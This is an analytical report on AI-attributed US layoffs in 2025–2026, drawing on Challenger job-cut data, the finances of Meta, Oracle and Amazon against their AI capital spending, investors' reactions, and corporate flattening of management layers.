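Amazon's two rounds of cuts seem to have been counted under different headings, even though the reason was the same. Employers attributed only 7,624 cuts in the whole economy to AI in January 2026, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026). Amazon's 16,000 cannot be among them, but would fit under restructuring, which accounted for 20,044 cuts that month.

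However, Challenger probably did count Amazon's 14,000 October cuts as AI-attributed, although Jassy had said they were not really due to AI. Fortune (2025) reported 31,039 AI-attributed cuts for that month. Judging by Challenger's running totals, tech companies announced about 38,900 cuts in September and October 2025 together, or about 24,900 without Amazon's. If Challenger left Amazon out of the AI count, employers outside tech must have attributed at least 6,000 October cuts to AI. That seems unlikely, because few of them mentioned AI at the time.

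Whether "possibly AI" cuts are counted also affects the trend. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists 20,219 such cuts in 2025, on top of 54,836 attributed to AI outright. In the first eight months of 2026, the "possibly AI" heading contained only the twelve nurses. Cuts attributed to AI outright rose by 160% between the first eleven months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. With the "possibly AI" cuts included, the rise was about 90%, assuming that few of them came after August 2026. Part of the 160% rise may therefore come from employers naming AI where they would earlier have mentioned "technology".

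Andy Challenger said that companies had gone from hedging about AI's role in layoffs to citing it aggressively, and that naming AI can win over investors but drive away current and future employees. In an extreme example of investors' enthusiasm reported by CBS News, shares of the shoe company Allbirds rose about 600% after it announced a move into AI. Companies therefore have a motive for AI washing, or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. They also have a motive to keep quiet about AI when it really is the cause, because employees dislike such announcements, so the count of AI layoffs could be too high or too low. Challenger expects companies to become more guarded as governments begin to regulate the subject, which would make the count harder to interpret again.

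Kiernan Green wrote in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that a plan looks a lot like plain cost-cutting if the company can't name the work it is redesigning or the skills it is building. Salesforce easily passes this test because Benioff said which work the agents had taken over, but Visa, which spoke only generally about reshaping work, does not.

### AI-attributed cuts since 2023

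In 2023, Challenger, Gray & Christmas added AI to its list of reasons for job cuts. The firm's *Job Cuts Announced By US-Based Companies Surge 136% to 82,307* (2024) dates the first case to May 2023. The table below gives the number of cuts attributed to AI each year. The 2023 figure comes from the firm, the 2025 figure from its December report, and the 2026 figure from Human Resources Director. The 2024 figure is the firm's running total minus the figures for the other years.

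| Year | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (from May) | 4,247 | 721,677 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 12,742 | 761,358 | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| 2026 (to end of November) | 142,393 | 692,510 | 20.6% |

The number of job cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026 was 2.6 times that of a year earlier. AI's share of all cuts grew faster, more than quadrupling, because total cuts across the economy fell. Government cuts swelled the 2025 total, but even without them, AI's share rose from about 6% in 2025 to 21% in 2026.

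These figures cover every industry. The monthly figures show that many of the 142,393 AI-attributed cuts were at banks, insurers, manufacturers and other employers outside tech. Dividing that total by the 178,450 tech cuts of the same months therefore would not give AI's share of tech layoffs.

| Month of 2026 | AI-attributed cuts | Share of all cuts | Tech cuts, for any reason |
|---|---|---|---|
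| January | 7,624 | 7% | 22,291 |
| February | 4,680 | 10% | 11,039 |
| March | 15,341 | 25% | 18,720 |
| April | 21,490 | 26% | 33,361 |
| May | 38,579 | 40% | 38,242 |
| June | 14,029 | 31% | 15,503 |
| July | 10,970 | 33% | 9,867 |
| August | 3,462 | 7% | 6,103 |
| September | 3,961 | 9% | – |
| October | 1,265 | 3% | – |
| November | 20,992 | 28% | 6,949 |

Most of the table comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' monthly reports, including *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026). The March figures come from Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2026), and the February and September figures follow from the running totals. Tech companies announced 16,375 cuts in September and October together.

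In May, July and November, employers attributed more cuts to AI than the tech industry announced for all reasons. The excess totals 15,483, so at least that many AI-attributed cuts were outside tech. At most 126,910 were therefore in tech, equal to 71% of all tech cuts. The real share is lower. In May, for example, financial technology companies, which Challenger counts separately from tech, announced 5,731 cuts, and most of them cited AI.

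For most of the year, AI was still the main reason tech companies gave for cuts. Andy Challenger said in August that AI-related cutting had been limited outside tech. By the end of July, employers in all industries had attributed 112,713 cuts to AI, and tech's cuts for any reason totaled 149,023. Even if a quarter of the AI-attributed cuts were in other industries, tech companies would have named AI for more than half of their cuts.

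The number of cuts attributed to AI also swings sharply from month to month. October 2025 accounted for 57% of that year's total, while December had only 142 such cuts. In 2026, AI was the leading reason employers gave every month from March to July, then fell to fourth place in August. Employers attributed fewer than 1,300 cuts to AI that October and almost 21,000 in November.

The swings in the monthly totals come from a small number of large employers and from Challenger's practice of counting multi-year plans in full at the outset, since neither the technology nor the economy changed sixteenfold in a month. Procter & Gamble's announcements probably account for much of November's jump. Consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and Blumenfeld put the total for Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, at 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Tech companies and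 insurers together announced only 12,660, so at least 8,300 of November's AI-attributed cuts must have come from other industries. If most of those were at Procter & Gamble, a large part of the month's AI-attributed total consists of jobs the company intends to eliminate at some point before 2030.

Large AI-attributed layoffs came from makers of household goods and from insurers in November. Earlier in the year, they had come mostly from tech companies such as Block, Snap and Atlassian, which CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) lists. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, the industry's highest monthly total on record, and Allstate, a large American insurer, cited AI as a factor in its reductions. Andy Challenger said these employers were tying AI and automation to long-term plans for how work gets done.

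The spread to other industries is recent and may not last. By July 2026, Challenger had recorded only one layoff that a hospital or other health-care employer attributed to AI, when a California telehealth company cut 39 jobs in October 2025. Even in November, employers attributed 25,107 cuts, a third of the total, to market and economic conditions, more than they attributed to AI.

### The reasons recorded in 2022 and 2023

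Employers in the first wave gave Challenger's staff very different reasons. Cost-cutting was the top reason in 2022, accounting for more than 82,000 of 363,824 announced cuts, according to Newsio (2023). By December, the main reason was falling demand, which accounted for 37.6% of that month's cuts, while market and economic conditions accounted for another 17.8%, according to CME Group (2023). Andy Challenger said at the time that employers seemed to be planning for a downturn.

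These figures also cover all industries. Challenger, Gray & Christmas (2023) counted 97,171 tech cuts in 2022, or 27% of the total. Tech's share was 26% in the first eleven months of 2026, so a change in its share can't explain why the reasons companies gave changed between those two years.

The next table compares 2023 with the first eight months of 2026, the latest period for which Challenger's full list of reasons is available. The 2023 figures come from Investment Wiki's *Challenger Job Cuts*, which reproduces the firm's list.

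| Stated reason | Share of cuts in 2023 | Share of cuts, January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market and economic conditions | 32% | 20% |
| No reason given | 17% | 0.4% |
| Closing of a store, unit or plant | 16% | 17% |
| Cost-cutting | 10% | 7% |
| Restructuring | 8% | 14% |
| Bankruptcy | 4% | 2% |
| Fall in demand | 3% | 2% |
| Loss of a contract | 2% | 8% |
| Artificial intelligence | 0.6% | 22% |

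The share of cuts that employers attributed to AI rose by about 21 percentage points, while the share they blamed on the economy fell by 12. The share attributed to restructuring also rose, as one would expect if more companies were reorganising for speed. These changes appear to strongly support the contrast between the two waves, with employers blaming the economy in 2023 and AI in 2026.

The largest fall, however, was in cuts for which employers gave no reason, from 123,557 in 2023 to 1,912 in the first eight months of 2026. Some employers who now cite AI might have given no reason in 2023. If so, their citing AI reflects a change in how companies announce layoffs more than a change in why they make them.

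Challenger also had no heading for AI in 2022, which probably makes little difference to the comparison because ChatGPT appeared so late that year. The firm's 2025 and 2026 lists have a more serious gap, with no heading for overhiring. Most of the big tech companies' chief executives gave overhiring as the reason for the first wave, and Andy Challenger himself blamed 2025's tech cuts on overhiring over the previous decade as well as on the industry's rapid move to AI. A company still correcting its pandemic hiring has to appear under another heading, such as restructuring or cost-cutting, and can appear under AI if its announcement also mentions it.

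## Are profitable companies cutting jobs to pay for AI?

Most of the largest companies in the 2025–2026 wave were growing and profitable when they cut jobs, and Meta told its staff that the savings would help offset other investments. But the savings are tiny compared with the spending. Meta's savings are about 2% of what it plans to spend on data centres, chips and other equipment in 2026. Layoffs do more to protect reported profits than to pay for this spending. At Oracle, which has borrowed heavily, they also help cover the interest.

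### How strong were the companies when they cut?

The table compares four large employers in the two waves of layoffs. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital expenditure. A company can report a large profit while its free cash flow is negative, because the cost of a new data centre reduces cash immediately but is deducted from profit gradually.

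Meta's 2026 figures come from Meta (2026), its second-quarter results, and Oracle's from Oracle (2026). The others come from the companies' annual results.

| Company | Period | Revenue growth | Net profit | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2022 | −1% | $23.2 billion | $18.4 billion |
| Meta | January–June 2026 | 30% | $42.6 billion | $13.2 billion |
| Amazon | 2022 | 9% | −$2.7 billion | −$11.6 billion |
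| Amazon | 2025 | 12% | $77.7 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2023 | 7% | $72.4 billion | $59.5 billion |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | 15% | $101.8 billion | $71.6 billion |
| Oracle | Year to May 2023 | 18% | $8.5 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Oracle | Year to May 2026 | 17% | $17.1 billion | −$23.7 billion |

All four companies made more profit in the second wave, and three of them were growing faster. Oracle was not, but only because its purchase of the health-records company Cerner in 2022 added most of that year's new revenue. Amazon's 2022 loss exaggerates the contrast in profit, since most of the loss came from a fall in the value of its stake in the carmaker Rivian.

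Free cash flow, unlike profit, has fallen sharply at Oracle, Meta and Amazon. Oracle's went from comfortably positive to deeply negative. Meta's was $784 million in the quarter when it made its cuts, down from $8.5 billion a year earlier. Amazon's had recovered by 2025 but then shrank again. It was $1.2 billion in the twelve months to March 2026, down from $25.9 billion a year before, according to ComSoc Techblog's *Big Tech AI spending binge results in massive job cuts!* (2026).

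Some companies in the second wave were struggling. Intel lost $18.8 billion in 2024 and set out in 2025 to cut its core workforce by about 15%. Snap, which owns Snapchat, has made operating losses year after year, yet its workforce is 65% above its pre-pandemic level, according to ComSoc Techblog. When Pinterest announced layoffs in January 2026, analysts at RBC Capital said investors took them as a sign that revenue would fall short. These cuts look much like those of 2022, although Pinterest's announcement focused on AI.

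### How much the companies plan to spend

Charles Fitzgerald, an investor who tracks the capital expenditure of the biggest cloud companies, collected their forecasts for 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, gives these figures:

| Company | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
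| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | at least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The total has hardly changed since July, when it was $720–745 billion. Meta raised the bottom of its range in October, while Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late. The four companies spent more than $210 billion between July and September, 84% more than in the same months of 2025.

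Other totals cover different companies. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports up to $828 billion by including SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Analysts expect higher totals in 2027. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) cites S&P Global's figures for all tech infrastructure, which rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027.

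### What Meta's cuts save

On 23 April 2026 Meta told employees that it would lay off about 10% of them, roughly 8,000 people, and leave 6,000 open positions unfilled. The layoffs began on 20 May. Janelle Gale, Meta's head of people, wrote that they would make the company more efficient and "allow us to offset the other investments we're making", according to NewKerala's *Tech Layoffs Intensify as Meta and LinkedIn Restructure for AI* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg told staff that people and computing were Meta's two main costs, and that spending more on one left less for the other.

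Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, estimated that Meta's 8,000 job cuts would save $3 billion a year. That is $375,000 per job, or $750 million a quarter in total. The quarterly saving equals 2.4% of Meta's capital expenditure in the second quarter, which was $31.08 billion.

Mahaney's figure may be too low. Meta's share-based pay alone averaged about $100,000 per employee in that quarter, or $400,000 a year, though very large packages for AI researchers raise the average. If each lost job had cost Meta $600,000 a year, the saving would be $4.8 billion, still less than 4% of capital expenditure. Part of that saving would be in shares, which Meta can't use to buy chips. Even dismissing all of the nearly 78,000 people Meta employed in March would save only $29 billion a year at Mahaney's figure, about a fifth of the capital expenditure planned for 2026.

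The savings also take time to arrive. Meta recorded $1.18 billion in severance costs, equal to almost five months of savings. Even if all 8,000 people had left the payroll on 1 June, the company would have saved only about $600 million after severance by the end of the year. Most of them were still in its headcount of 75,472 at the end of June. Without them, Meta would have had about 67,500 employees, almost the same number as at the end of 2023.

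Meta's forecasts are even stronger evidence against the idea that layoffs pay for the building programme. The week after it announced the cuts, the company raised its planned capital expenditure for 2026 by $10 billion, more than three years of the savings Mahaney estimated. It attributed the increase to higher component prices and extra data-centre costs. As some analysts pointed out, Meta did not change its forecast for total expenses, so it had either already allowed for the savings or expected to spend them elsewhere.

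Meta freed far more money by halting share buybacks than by cutting jobs. It spent $22.9 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026, a difference equal to more than seven years of savings from the layoffs. Meta also borrowed $24.9 billion in the second quarter, although its operations brought in just enough cash to cover that quarter's capital expenditure.

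Some of the money saved on salaries probably went to other employees. The Republic's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025) quoted Meta's warning that pay, particularly for AI specialists, would be the second-largest cause of its rising costs. Meta's quarterly share-based pay rose by $2.8 billion between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while headcount fell by 1%. That increase was nearly as large as the saving expected over a full year from 8,000 layoffs.

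Across the tech industry, the savings from job cuts are also smaller than the increase in planned spending. Challenger counted 178,450 tech job cuts from January to November. If each saved as much as Mahaney's estimate implies for Meta, which is very unlikely, the total would be about $67 billion a year. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have raised their spending forecasts for 2026 by more than that since January.

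### Oracle's tighter finances

Oracle sells databases and business software, and in recent years it has also been building data centres for AI companies, including OpenAI. Its workforce fell from 162,000 to 141,000 in the year to May 2026, according to *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs, SEC filing blames AI* (Stan, 2026). This is a net decrease, so more than 21,000 people left if Oracle was also hiring.

Oracle stated in its annual filing that its use of AI had led to job cuts and might lead to more. Companies word such filings carefully because investors can sue over misleading statements. But the filing doesn't include the number of jobs that AI replaced. Stan's most specific example is a team of 47 database administrators in Austin whose work AI agents reportedly took over. The investment bank TD Cowen estimated that 8,000 to 10,000 of the cuts were at Oracle Health, formerly Cerner, while teams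 working on cloud infrastructure and AI lost few people and in some cases grew. That pattern is at least as consistent with a company moving money out of slower businesses as with one replacing workers with software.

No published estimate of Oracle's saving per job is as specific as Mahaney's for Meta. About two-thirds of Oracle's employees work outside the United States, many in countries with lower salaries, so $150,000 a year per job is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, having 21,000 fewer employees would save Oracle about $3.2 billion a year, or just under 6% of its $55.7 billion capital expenditure in the same year. The share would be about 4% if each job cost $100,000 a year, and about 8% if each cost $200,000.

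The saving is still small, but Oracle needs it more than Meta does. Oracle's capital expenditure exceeded the cash from its operations by $23.7 billion, and a saving of $3.2 billion would close about an eighth of that gap. It covered most of the rest from the $43 billion it borrowed and the $5 billion it raised by selling shares during the year. By the end of August its debt had reached $125 billion, and it had less cash and a lower credit rating than its main cloud rivals, according to 凤凰网's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on its results.

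Oracle also has to pay interest on that debt. It reported interest costs of $4.6 billion for the year, up $1.0 billion. The assumed saving would cover about two-thirds of that total, or three times the increase. Cutting jobs therefore can't pay for Oracle's data centres, but it can make lenders more confident that the company will keep up its payments.

Oracle plans more job cuts. Free Press Journal's *Oracle To Spend $700 Million To Expand Job Cuts* reported in September that the company had raised the expected cost of its restructuring plan, mostly severance, to $2.8 billion. Oracle also expects capital expenditure of $90–95 billion in the year to May 2027. Customers will pay for some of the equipment in advance, which should limit Oracle's own share to $70 billion, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*. Those prepayments will cover at least $20 billion, several times what Oracle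 can save through layoffs.

### What a small saving can still do

A company pays for a server upfront but spreads the cost over the server's expected life as a yearly charge against profit, called depreciation. Google writes off its servers over six years, so buying $6 billion of servers reduces its cash by $6 billion immediately and its profit by $1 billion a year for six years. At the same rate, Meta's saving of $3 billion a year would offset the depreciation on $18 billion of servers.

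Layoffs can therefore protect profit for a while, even when they make little difference to cash. Meta's depreciation and amortisation (a similar charge for assets such as patents) rose by $2.0 billion between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. A saving of $750 million a quarter would offset more than a third of that rise and add 1.2 percentage points to Meta's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. The margin fell from 43% to 31% over the same period, so the layoffs could only soften the decline. Depreciation will keep rising as Meta's new data centres open, while the saving will stay roughly the same.

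Meta had a particular reason to protect its profit. In January it had told investors that its operating profit would be higher in 2026 than in 2025 despite the extra spending, and it repeated the forecast in July. Saving $3 billion a year through the layoffs would help Meta meet that forecast, but other costs could easily outweigh the savings. Gerut reported that a settlement with state attorneys general over young people's safety cost Meta about $10 billion in the third quarter, more than the layoffs would save in three years.

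Oracle's accounts show the effect more clearly. Between March and May 2026, the cost of running its cloud and software business was $1.9 billion higher than a year earlier, while its spending on sales, research and administration fell by $302 million, offsetting about a sixth of the increase. Its operating margin stayed at 32%, even after $823 million in restructuring costs, mainly because of rapid revenue growth. Oracle also credited "operating efficiency actions", and its finance chief, Hilary Maxson, later told analysts that such measures were protecting margins.

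The strongest argument that layoffs fund AI is that companies can borrow against the savings. At 5% interest, savings of $3 billion a year would repay a loan of about $15 billion over six years, the lifetime of Google's servers. That loan would cover about a ninth of Meta's capital expenditure in 2026, compared with 2% for a single year's savings. But repaying it would use up six years of savings, and Meta expects to spend heavily again in 2027.

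### How investors responded

Investors rewarded Meta for cutting costs in 2023, when its share price nearly tripled, but not in 2026. The shares slipped on the day Meta announced the layoffs and fell further the following week, when it raised its spending plans. By 20 May, when the layoffs began, the shares were down nearly 9% for the year, according to NewKerala. JPMorgan Chase analysts downgraded the shares, saying that Meta would find it harder than its rivals to earn a return on its AI spending.

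Mahaney had expected Meta to put the savings back into investment, which may explain the difference. Meta lowered its spending plans when it cut staff in 2023, but in 2026 it was doubling its capital expenditure while cutting staff. Investors seem to have cared more about total spending than about headcount. Meta's shares had also fallen in October 2025, when it warned of higher expenses without announcing mass layoffs.

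Investors reacted very differently to job cuts at the payments company Block. On 26 February 2026 it announced that it would cut about 40% of its workforce, more than 4,000 people, and its shares quickly rose by more than 20%. Jack Dorsey, its chief executive, said that AI tools and smaller teams had changed how the company could work. Block doesn't build giant data centres, so investors could expect most of the savings to become profit. But it also published its quarterly results that day, and analysts at Morgan Stanley also cited its general momentum when they later upgraded the shares. Before the announcement, the shares had been down about 16% for the year, and by the end of April they were up about 8%.

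Pinterest's shares fell after it announced AI-focused layoffs in January, so mentioning AI was not enough to please investors. Investors appear to welcome layoffs when they expect profits to rise, and to worry when layoffs suggest weak sales or when the company will immediately spend the savings on something else.

These are single cases, and in each of them investors were also reacting to other news. The best-known large study of layoffs and share prices, Henry Farber and Kevin Hallock's *The Changing Relationship between Job Loss Announcements and Stock Prices* (2009), examined thousands of announcements by large American companies and found that investors' reactions became less negative between 1970 and 1999. Its data end long before either wave, so it can't show whether investors now react more favourably to layoffs that a company attributes to AI. Testing that would require comparing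 many announcements, some mentioning AI and some not, after removing the effects of results and spending forecasts published on the same day.

### The autumn fall in AI shares

On 30 October 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology, lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributed the fall partly to worry about AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from Intel. Alphabet had just lost almost $500 billion after publishing its results, and Meta's shares had dropped about 10% since its results the week before, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). Oracle's shares were down about 22% for the year by 10 September, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies had risen about 11%.

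The sell-off came too late to have caused the cuts that Meta, Oracle and Amazon made earlier in the year. But investors were worried partly about a shortage of cash that had begun before then. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Fitzgerald calculated that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had free cash flow of $62 billion over the previous twelve months, 70% less than a year earlier. Most of these companies cut jobs while their sales and profits were strong, but several had little cash to spare.

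They had brought that shortage on themselves. Meta couldn't make advertisers spend more in 2022, but it could have ordered fewer chips in 2026. Such decisions become harder to reverse once a company has signed contracts. By the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion in future purchases, along with $152 billion in leases that had not yet started and other obligations. A company with commitments like these can cut its payroll much faster than its spending on data centres. If AI revenue then falls short of expectations, the company will have built too much, a mistake similar to hiring too many people in 2021.

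Growth has also slowed in some of the businesses that fund the construction. Amazon's advertising revenue grew by 11% in the third quarter, its slowest rate since the company began reporting it separately in 2022. Google's advertising growth was the weakest in five quarters. Both slowdowns are much milder than the stall of 2022, but they make it harder to fund the spending from existing products.

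A shortage of cash still doesn't explain every cut. Microsoft had positive free cash flow in the third quarter and earned nearly $134 billion in its latest financial year. Yet in April it offered voluntary buyouts that could cover about 8,750 employees, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, said its headcount would fall as it tried to work faster. Block, Snap and Pinterest also cut jobs, without funding data centres on anything like Microsoft's scale.

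The fall in share prices had also not led to more layoffs by the end of November. US tech employers announced far fewer cuts that month than in the spring, when AI shares were doing better. Companies may need longer to respond. Many time their layoffs to fit their winter budgets, so the first months of 2027 will be a better test.

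## Are middle managers the main target, and is that new?

Several companies in the 2025–2026 wave, including Microsoft, said they were cutting jobs because they had too many layers of management. But managers made up only about a sixth of the people Microsoft dismissed in its home state in May 2025, roughly their share of its staff. Cutting management layers is also not new. Meta did it in 2023, and the most widely quoted figure for middle managers' share of layoffs comes from that year.

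### How flattening works

The number of managers a company needs depends on its span of control, the number of people who report directly to one manager. Suppose a company has 10,000 individual contributors, who manage nobody, and each manager has six direct reports. The contributors need 1,667 managers, who need 278 managers of their own, and so on up to the chief executive. The table compares this company with one where each manager has ten direct reports.

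| Layer of management | Managers needed, span of 6 | Managers needed, span of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First (manages contributors) | 1,667 | 1,000 |
| Second | 278 | 100 |
| Third | 46 | 10 |
| Fourth | 8 | 1 |
| Fifth | 1 | – |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,111 |

The wider span removes 889 managers (44%) and one layer of management. A contributor's question now reaches the chief executive in four steps instead of five.

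But those 889 managers are only 7% of the company's 12,000 employees. Meta cut about 10% of its staff in 2026, Coinbase 14% and Intuit 17%. To make a cut that large, the company in the table would have to dismiss many other people even if it dismissed every surplus manager. It might also dismiss far fewer than 889 managers, because it can turn some into individual contributors. Flattening and layoffs are therefore separate decisions, although companies often announce them together.

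Everyone except the chief executive has one manager, so managers' share of the staff is roughly one divided by the average number of direct reports per manager. Managers are 17% of employees if they average six direct reports each, and 10% if they average ten. A layoff therefore makes a company flatter only if managers make up a larger share of the people dismissed than of the staff.

### Which management tasks could AI take over?

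A manager can oversee only so many people because it takes time to collect progress reports, pass them upwards, arrange meetings and get decisions from senior staff. *The megamanager era* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists scheduling, summarising performance reviews, tracking project deadlines and noticing early signs of trouble in a team among the tasks that AI might handle. If AI saves each manager enough time, a company can enlarge its teams and employ fewer managers. Jack Dorsey of Block and the investor Roelof Botha have gone further, proposing that AI do much of a company's coordination.

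Hywel Carver, a former chief technology officer and the founder of Skiller Whale, offered another explanation in LeadDev's *Coinbase flattens management and trims workforce in AI-driven restructure* (2026). He argued that AI reduces how much of the code developers have to keep in their heads and how much technology chiefs have to remember about the company. In his view, both can then take a broader view, so the company may need fewer layers of management between them.

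That leaves the parts of the job that depend on knowing people, such as coaching, giving feedback and arguing for a junior employee's promotion. Neil Thompson, who studies AI and work at MIT, told Lichtenberg that automation helps workers when it removes the tasks that don't need their expertise. Managers would benefit if they could spend the hours saved on coaching, but if their employer doubles the size of their teams, managing the extra people may use up those hours.

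Some observers doubted that AI had much to do with the cuts in management. "You're not expecting ChatGPT to replace the manager," Daniel Zhao, an economist at the jobs site Glassdoor, said in KSL's *Microsoft lays off about 3% of its workforce*. He pointed out that fast-growing companies add managers to coordinate their teams, and don't ask whether they need those managers until growth slows. This explanation would apply equally well to the 2023 cuts.

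### What the companies did

In September 2024, before the second wave began, Amazon CEO Andy Jassy asked each main division to raise its ratio of individual contributors to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. He wrote that years of rapid hiring had added managers and layers, and with them "pre-meetings for the pre-meetings for the decision meetings". His memo mentioned generative AI as one of Amazon's new investments, but not as a reason for needing fewer managers.

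If the number of contributors stays the same, raising the ratio of contributors to managers by 15% means having 13% fewer managers. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated that this would remove 13,834 of Amazon's roughly 105,800 managers, according to Entrepreneur. The estimate assumes that 7% of Amazon's workforce was in management, so it is not a count of jobs that Amazon cut.

Fortune (2025) reported that Jassy said in the spring of 2025 that Amazon had passed the ratio target. The company still cited excess layers as a reason for its layoffs that October. Those layers may have remained because a division can meet a ratio target by merging small teams at the bottom without removing any management layers above them.

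In August 2025, Brian Welle, who runs Google's workforce analytics, told staff that the company had 35% fewer managers of small teams than a year earlier, according to Newsio's *Google has eliminated 35% of managers overseeing small teams in past year* (2025). People Matters' *Google cuts 35% of small-team managers in efficiency drive* explains that the figure covers managers with fewer than three direct reports, and that many of those managers stayed as individual contributors.

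Some later accounts exaggerate Google's management cut. HR Brew's *Middle managers are getting exorcised from org charts* (2025) states that Google reduced its management headcount by 35%. In December 2024, Allwork.Space reported Sundar Pichai's announcement that Google had cut 10% of its managerial roles, which is a better guide to the overall scale.

Intel reported the largest reduction in management layers. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told employees in July 2025 that the company had cut the number of layers by about 50%, mostly while reducing its workforce in the second quarter (Tan, 2025, *Steps in the Right Direction*). Its finance chief, David Zinsner, called the approach "surgical" (HR Grapevine, 2025).

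Halving the layers throughout an evenly structured company of 100,000 people, from eight to four, would raise the average number of direct reports per manager from about four to about eighteen. Intel more likely shortened its longest chains of command, where managers had only a few direct reports each. Tan's stated aim was to remove bureaucracy and speed up a company that was losing money, which would have been an equally good reason in 2022.

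Layoff records make it possible to check Microsoft's explanation for its cuts. Amy Hood told investors in April 2025 that the company was increasing its agility "by reducing layers with fewer managers", as Fortune (2025) reported. In May it cut about 6,000 jobs, nearly 2,000 of them in Washington state, where it had to report the types of job it was eliminating.

*Microsoft layoffs hit coders hardest with AI costs on the rise* (Ford and Day, 2025) reports that about 17% of the people Microsoft laid off in Washington were managers, about the same as managers' share of the whole company at the end of 2023. By that comparison, the layoffs would have left the average Microsoft manager with about six direct reports, as before. Software engineers lost 817 jobs, about 41% of the Washington total, according to Halverson in *Hit hardest in Microsoft layoffs?*.

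Microsoft may still have become flatter in other ways. Washington accounted for only a third of the cuts, and the company could have turned managers into individual contributors without reporting a layoff. Halverson saw internal memos in which the company promised to give managers more direct reports. But the records don't support the claim that the layoffs mainly affected managers.

They do show heavy losses among people whose job is to coordinate work. Product managers, who decide what a product should do and guide its development, lost 373 jobs. Another 349 of those laid off had "program management" in their titles, and only about 16% of them managed anyone. Together these groups made up more than a third of the Washington layoffs. Reports that "managers" are losing their jobs can easily conflate people who have the word in their title with people who supervise staff.

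Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax, announced about 3,000 job cuts in May 2026. In *Intuit CFO on why the company is simplifying its structure* (Estrada, 2026), its finance chief, Sandeep Aujla, said the company had looked at every layer of management, "not just middle management". He said it had also cut project management and business operations jobs because a flatter company needs less coordination between teams.

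Intuit blamed "too many organizational layers" for slowing it down (Christopher, 2026). Its executives told investors that the decision to cut jobs was "not about AI", according to CFO Dive, though the company was also cutting costs to invest in AI. Intuit had cut 1,800 jobs in 2024 and described that round as a shift towards AI. Removing management layers therefore doesn't always mean a company believes AI can do its managers' work.

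Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, made the connection with AI most directly. Brian Armstrong, its chief executive, announced in May 2026 that the company would have no more than five layers below himself and the chief operating officer. Fortune (2026) reported that he also wanted to replace "pure managers" with "player-coaches", who lead a team while doing the same kind of work as its members. Armstrong said AI let teams build in days what used to take weeks, but he blamed the cuts partly on a slump in the cryptocurrency market.

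The limit of five layers is a smaller change than asking every manager to do a contributor's work as well. The Queen Zone's *12 things the 2026 tech layoffs reveal about corporate America* puts the cut at about 700 jobs, which implies that roughly 4,300 people remained. An evenly structured company of that size can fit everyone into five layers if managers have just over five direct reports on average. Like Intel's reform, the rule mainly prevents long chains of managers with few direct reports.

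### Meta flattened in 2023

The same complaints about management were common in the first wave. In October 2022, around the time he bought Twitter, Elon Musk wrote that "there seem to be 10 people 'managing' for every one person coding" (Fortune, 2023). By early February 2023, Mark Zuckerberg was calling Meta too slow and bloated, and promising to cut middle managers. Some managers had to become individual contributors or leave, according to Fortune (2023).

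Mark Zuckerberg wrote in March 2023, when he announced Meta's second round of layoffs, that the company would remove layers of management and ask many managers to become individual contributors. Many managers had only a few direct reports, he explained, because Meta had been growing fast and needed spare managers for future hires. Now that growth had slowed, Meta would give its remaining managers larger teams, generally of no more than ten people.

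Google followed almost the same policy two years later. Both companies combined very small teams and moved some of the managers into other work. Zuckerberg said a flatter company would make decisions faster, the reason Jassy and Aujla later gave. He did not claim that AI would do the managers' jobs.

Meta has since gone far beyond its own limit on at least one team. Its applied AI engineering team, formed in 2026, was to have 50 employees for each manager, according to *Meta's new AI team has 50 engineers per boss* (Zillman, 2026). Lichtenberg describes this as about double what companies once considered the maximum. Because this is one specialised team, its ratio is not a guide to Meta as a whole.

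### Managers' share of layoffs before and during 2023

Live Data Technologies, which tracks people's jobs, produced the main figures on managers for the first wave. Middle managers accounted for 31.5% of layoffs in 2023, up from 19.7% in 2018 (VCPost, *Middle Managers at Risk of Being Laid Off*, 2024). *Why Are Companies Cutting Middle Management?* (Tappe, 2024) gives an average of 22% for previous years, so the rise doesn't depend on comparing 2023 with an unusually low year. If middle managers are the new target of the 2025–2026 wave, their share of layoffs should be higher in that wave than in 2023.

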